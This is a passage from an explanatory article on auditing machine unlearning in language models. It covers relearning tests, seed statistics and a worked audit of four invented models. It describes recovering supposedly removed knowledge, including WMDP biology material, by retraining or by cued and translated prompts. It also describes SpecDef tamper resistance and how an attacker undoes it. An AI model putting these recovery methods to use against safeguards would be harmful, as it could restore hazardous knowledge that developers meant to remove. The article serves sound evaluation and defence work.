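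The low figure for RMU is hard to reconcile with the other results. RMU's median J-Access on TOFU was 0.88, and the RMU model in Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment regained 99% of its lost accuracy on WMDP. These experiments used different models and settings, and the two RMU rows in Song and colleagues' comparison show that RMU's effect depends on its settings. RMU also works by scrambling the model's internal values, so a simple classifier at the last layer may find little even if the weights still hold the facts. Recognising a text is also different from knowing the facts in it. A model could still recognise an author's name after losing every detail about the author, or stop recognising the name but keep some details.

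Goel and colleagues also give each question a risk score. If the classifiers put the probability that the question concerns forgotten material at *p*₁ for the original model and *p*₂ for the unlearned one,

risk = ½(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 give a risk score of 0.82, while 0.95 and 0.17 give 0.12. They used the score to decide which questions a model should decline, which brought the RMU model's answers closer to those of a retain-only model. They did not use it to forecast which facts would return. Song and colleagues' results suggest caution about doing so, because the best of six membership tests in their experiment picked the returning fact only 57.9% of the time.

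### Using internal measures with relearning

Internal measures are most useful for deciding which models to test by relearning. Once the retain-only baseline is ready, computing UDS takes about 19 seconds for a model with 1 billion weights and three minutes for one with 8 billion. A developer with hundreds of candidate models can score them all, then retrain the promising ones at several learning rates.

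An evaluator can also use a disagreement between the tests to decide what to do next. If a model has high J-Access and low UDS but does not relearn, the retraining settings may be wrong, and the evaluator should vary them before accepting the pass. If a model scores well on the internal measures but recovers unguessable held-out facts, the evaluator should base the verdict on the recovery, because those facts must have been in the weights.

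Neither internal measures nor relearning tests can certify that a particular fact is gone. An internal measure covers only the prompts, layers and forms of encoding that the evaluator chose, and in the one direct test of its predictions for single facts, accuracy was near chance. Retraining on the fact itself supplies the answer again, while retraining on other facts may leave this one suppressed even though the model still stores it. If a person asks a developer to delete their record, and 2.5% of similar records return in tests, the developer can report that rate but can't tell the person whether their own record would return.

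## A worked audit of four unlearned models

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on the birthplaces of 500 fictitious people, then tries four ways of making it forget them, and an evaluator has to judge the results. The example and the models' scores are invented, but the figures credited to named studies are real.

The developer trained the *refusal model* to answer "I don't know". The *scrambled model* was unlearned with a method like RMU, which disrupts internal representations. The *close model* behaves much like a retain-only model. The *damaged model* has learned everything slowly since its unlearning.

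Birthplaces suit an audit because nobody can work out one person's birthplace from another's. Invented facts also make retain-only models quick to train. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) report in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* that training a model with 1 billion weights on TOFU took roughly ten minutes. The developer can therefore train the original model five times with different random seeds, apply all four methods to each version, and train five retain-only models.

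The evaluator sets aside 200 birthplaces at random and runs five tests. Each test that involves training starts from a fresh copy of the model.

1. Ask plain questions and count the refusals.
2. Add cues by rewording the questions, translating them into Spanish and offering four towns to choose from.
3. Retrain on the other 300 birthplaces until the copy gets 80% of them right, then test it on the 200 held-out ones.
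4. Teach a false birthplace for each of the 300 people, and count how often the copy still writes the true one.
5. Teach 300 facts about an unrelated subject, and count the steps to 80%.

The table gives averages over the five seeds. The columns for held-out facts and old answers show by how many percentage points each model exceeded the retain-only models.

| Model | Refusal rate | Accuracy with cues | Steps to relearn (savings) | Extra held-out facts | Extra old answers | Steps to learn unrelated facts |
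|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 4% | 26% | 40 | – | – | 40 |
| Refusal | 97% | 69% | 14 (65%) | +47 | +16 | 41 |
| Scrambled | 1% | 27% | 30 (25%) | +38 | +1 | 43 |
| Close | 6% | 28% | 38 (5%) | +2 | 0 | 40 |
| Damaged | 2% | 24% | 84 (−110%) | +1 | 0 | 88 |

Results vary between seeds by about 5 points for accuracy with cues, 6 for held-out facts and 2 for old answers, so chance can produce differences of that size.

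### The refusal model

The refusal rate ranks this model first by a wide margin, but it does worst on every test of what the models remember. If it knows a share *k* of the towns and guesses among four options for the rest, its accuracy with cues should be

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 69% gives a *k* of about 59%. The model therefore retains more than half of the birthplaces, and the evaluator found this out without retraining the model.

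*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) reports a similar reversal on the RWKU benchmark. Refusal training initially gave the best results, but they became much worse when the experimenters used prompts designed to draw out hidden answers. The verdict still applies only to the model tested, since one of the refusal-trained models in Song and colleagues' experiment resisted retraining.

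### The scrambled model

This model almost never refuses, so it ranks last by refusal rate. After retraining on other birthplaces, it scores 38 points higher on the held-out ones than the retain-only models do, so its weights must have contained many of them before retraining. With cues but no retraining, it does no better than the retain-only models, which could be mistaken for evidence that the birthplaces are gone.

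The test results for this model conflict, but the recovery of unguessable facts is stronger evidence than the failed cues. The savings of 25% also suggest that the model kept something, but they probably understate how much, because some of the 30 steps only undid the scrambling. The false birthplaces increased the old answers by only one point, which is within chance, so the competing-answer test missed knowledge that was certainly there.

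### The close model

The close model relearned in 38 steps, two fewer than the retain-only models. To see whether this difference means anything, the evaluator looks at the separate runs:

| Model | Steps needed with each of the five seeds |
|---|---|
| Retain-only | 36, 38, 40, 42, 44 |
| Close | 34, 36, 38, 40, 42 |

Each row has a variance of 10, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is √(10/5 + 10/5) = 2 steps. With five runs in each group, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from −2.6 to 6.6 steps. Savings could be from about −7% to 17%, so the measured 5% is too small to count as evidence of memory.

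The close model's result isn't evidence of zero savings either. If the evaluator decided beforehand that savings below 20% would not matter, the model passes. If the limit was 10%, the audit is inconclusive, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many seeds. Zhou points out that the variation between seeds sets a minimum for such a limit but doesn't determine how large a difference matters in practice.

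The five runs must start from five separately trained models. With *I* trained models and *J* unlearning runs on each, Lanyon and colleagues give the variance of the average as

(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where the two σ² terms are the variance due to training and the variance due to unlearning. Suppose training accounts for 8 of the 10 units of variance here, and unlearning for 2. Five trained models, each unlearned once, give a variance of (8 + 2)/5 = 2. One trained model, unlearned ten times, gives 8 + 2/10 = 8.2, and no number of further unlearning runs can bring it below 8. In Lanyon and colleagues' experiments on removing whole classes of images, the training seed mattered more than the unlearning seed for most methods. Some methods give exactly the same result every time they start from the same model, so repeating them would make the result look perfectly certain.

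An average can also hide a failed run. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned models on WMDP's biology material and counted the steps to 60% accuracy. At one learning rate, a GradDiff model took 223 ± 248 steps over three seeds. These figures are consistent with two runs that took about 80 steps and one that hit the 510-step limit before reaching 60%. Evaluators should therefore publish the result of each run.

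An audit of four models on five tests involves 20 comparisons with the retain-only models. Even if the audited models were no different from the retain-only ones, about one comparison would fall outside its 95% range by chance. When Song and colleagues corrected for this in their audit, 73% of models were significantly above the retain-only level, compared with 85% above it by any margin.

### The damaged model

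This model was the slowest to relearn the removed facts, taking 84 steps, more than twice as many as the retain-only models. But it also took 88 steps to learn unrelated facts, so it is slow at learning in general, and its slow relearning isn't evidence of better removal. The four-step gap is too small to suggest that it still remembers the removed facts, especially since the variation between seeds is likely to be larger in a slower model.

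Rosati and colleagues show that a model can resist retraining without losing any information. Their method, SpecDef, takes a few layers and multiplies some of their *singular values*, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input, by a large factor. It then adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Even with a factor of a billion, the model's scores on standard tests changed by at most one point. With a factor of 10,000, retraining an unlearned Llama model made its predictions collapse at all five learning rates they tried. However, they also prove that an attacker can restore fast training by splitting each altered layer into several, which makes the model larger.

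The evaluator could try other learning rates on the damaged model, or look for a change of this kind and reverse it. Until a test works on the model, a failure to recover the held-out birthplaces is weak evidence that the model has lost them.

### How the ranking changes

The close model now ranks first, and the damaged model is unranked. The scrambled model ranks above the refusal model if the developer keeps the weights private, because ordinary users can get birthplaces out of the refusal model by changing the question. If the developer publishes the weights, both fail because anyone can retrain them.

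The evaluator also needs to check what else each method removed. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P., 2026) compared eleven unlearning methods on TOFU by four criteria, and no method met all four. Ten failed the criterion for retaining the knowledge they were supposed to keep. The eleventh passed it but failed another, because its answers could reveal which facts the developer had removed.

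### Which tests to run first

The full audit takes 75 training runs, because each of the three tests that involve training is run on five kinds of model with five seeds each. An evaluator with less money can do most of the audit with 23 runs by dropping each model as soon as the verdict is clear.

1. *Ask all the models plain and cued questions.* This needs no training, and the refusal model fails here.
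2. *Retrain one copy each of the other three models and of a retain-only model.* These four runs measure both savings and held-out recovery. With one seed instead of five, chance could produce a difference of about 13 points in held-out recovery, but the scrambled model's 38 points are well beyond that.
3. *Teach unrelated facts to the close, damaged and retain-only models.* These three runs show that the damaged model's slow relearning is not evidence of removal.
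4. *Repeat both training tests on the close and retain-only models with the other four seeds.* This takes 16 runs.

Most of the money goes to the close model, because a pass needs more evidence than a failure.

Tests that take little compute are good filters, but they are not accurate enough to decide whether a model passes. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) scored models by how much their written answers overlapped with the correct ones. When they paired a model that had trained on the forget set with one that had not, the first scored higher in 79% of pairs.

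Any money left over should go first to testing more learning rates and giving the close model a larger step budget. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) cites a recommendation from attack research to double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't become more successful. The competing-answer test can come last because there is little evidence that it detects hidden knowledge in unlearned models.

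If training is expensive, it can be worth unlearning each trained model more than once. Lanyon and colleagues' formula for the best number of unlearning runs per trained model, rounded up, is

J = √((σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning and testing))

With the example's variances of 2 and 8, one run is best if the two steps take equal compute, and two runs are best if training takes 16 times as much.

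### What the evaluator may write

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that passing a set of tests supports a claim of removal only for the routes, conditions and times tested. They want evaluators to set the pass marks in advance and to report untested routes separately from failed ones. The evaluator therefore states these conditions with every verdict:

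- *Data*: the developer taught the model 500 invented birthplaces by fine-tuning, and the evaluator used 300 of them for retraining.
- *Budget*: each copy trained for at most 120 steps, with a named optimiser and learning rate.
- *Formats*: the questions were plain, reworded or multiple-choice, in English and Spanish.
- *Comparison model*: five retain-only models had the same training without the 500 birthplaces.
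- *Facts tested*: the evaluator measured recovery on 200 birthplaces chosen at random and kept out of the retraining.

The retraining budget should include the learning rate because changing it can reverse the audit's result. Rosati and colleagues retrained a model protected by Tampering Attack Resistance. At a learning rate of one millionth, the model was still at 30.7% after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% after an average of 66 steps.

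The comparison model matters just as much. At the highest rate tested, an RMU model needed 23 steps on average, while one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models needed 126. The savings formula gives 82%, but the two models differ in more than their exposure to the biology, so the figure doesn't measure memory alone. Yoon and colleagues recommend that anyone without a true retain-only model name the substitute and explain what it does and does not approximate.

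The auditor must also state whether the verdict covers the weights or the whole product. Tiwary and colleagues' own system uses the original model to draft answers and rejects drafts that seem to contain material meant to be forgotten. This may keep the material from users, but the original weights still hold it.

With those conditions attached, the evaluator may write:

- *Refusal model*: "This model declines 97% of plain questions but still knows many of the birthplaces. With cues, it chose the right town 69% of the time, compared with 26% for retain-only models."
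- *Scrambled model*: "Our cues did not bring back the birthplaces, but many are still in the weights. Retraining on 300 of them restored others that were not in the training text."
- *Close model*: "We found no evidence that this model remembers the birthplaces. The tests could have missed savings of up to about 17%, or recovery of up to about 8 points on the held-out birthplaces."
- *Damaged model*: "We cannot say whether this model still holds the birthplaces, because it now takes more than twice as long as a retain-only model to learn unrelated facts."
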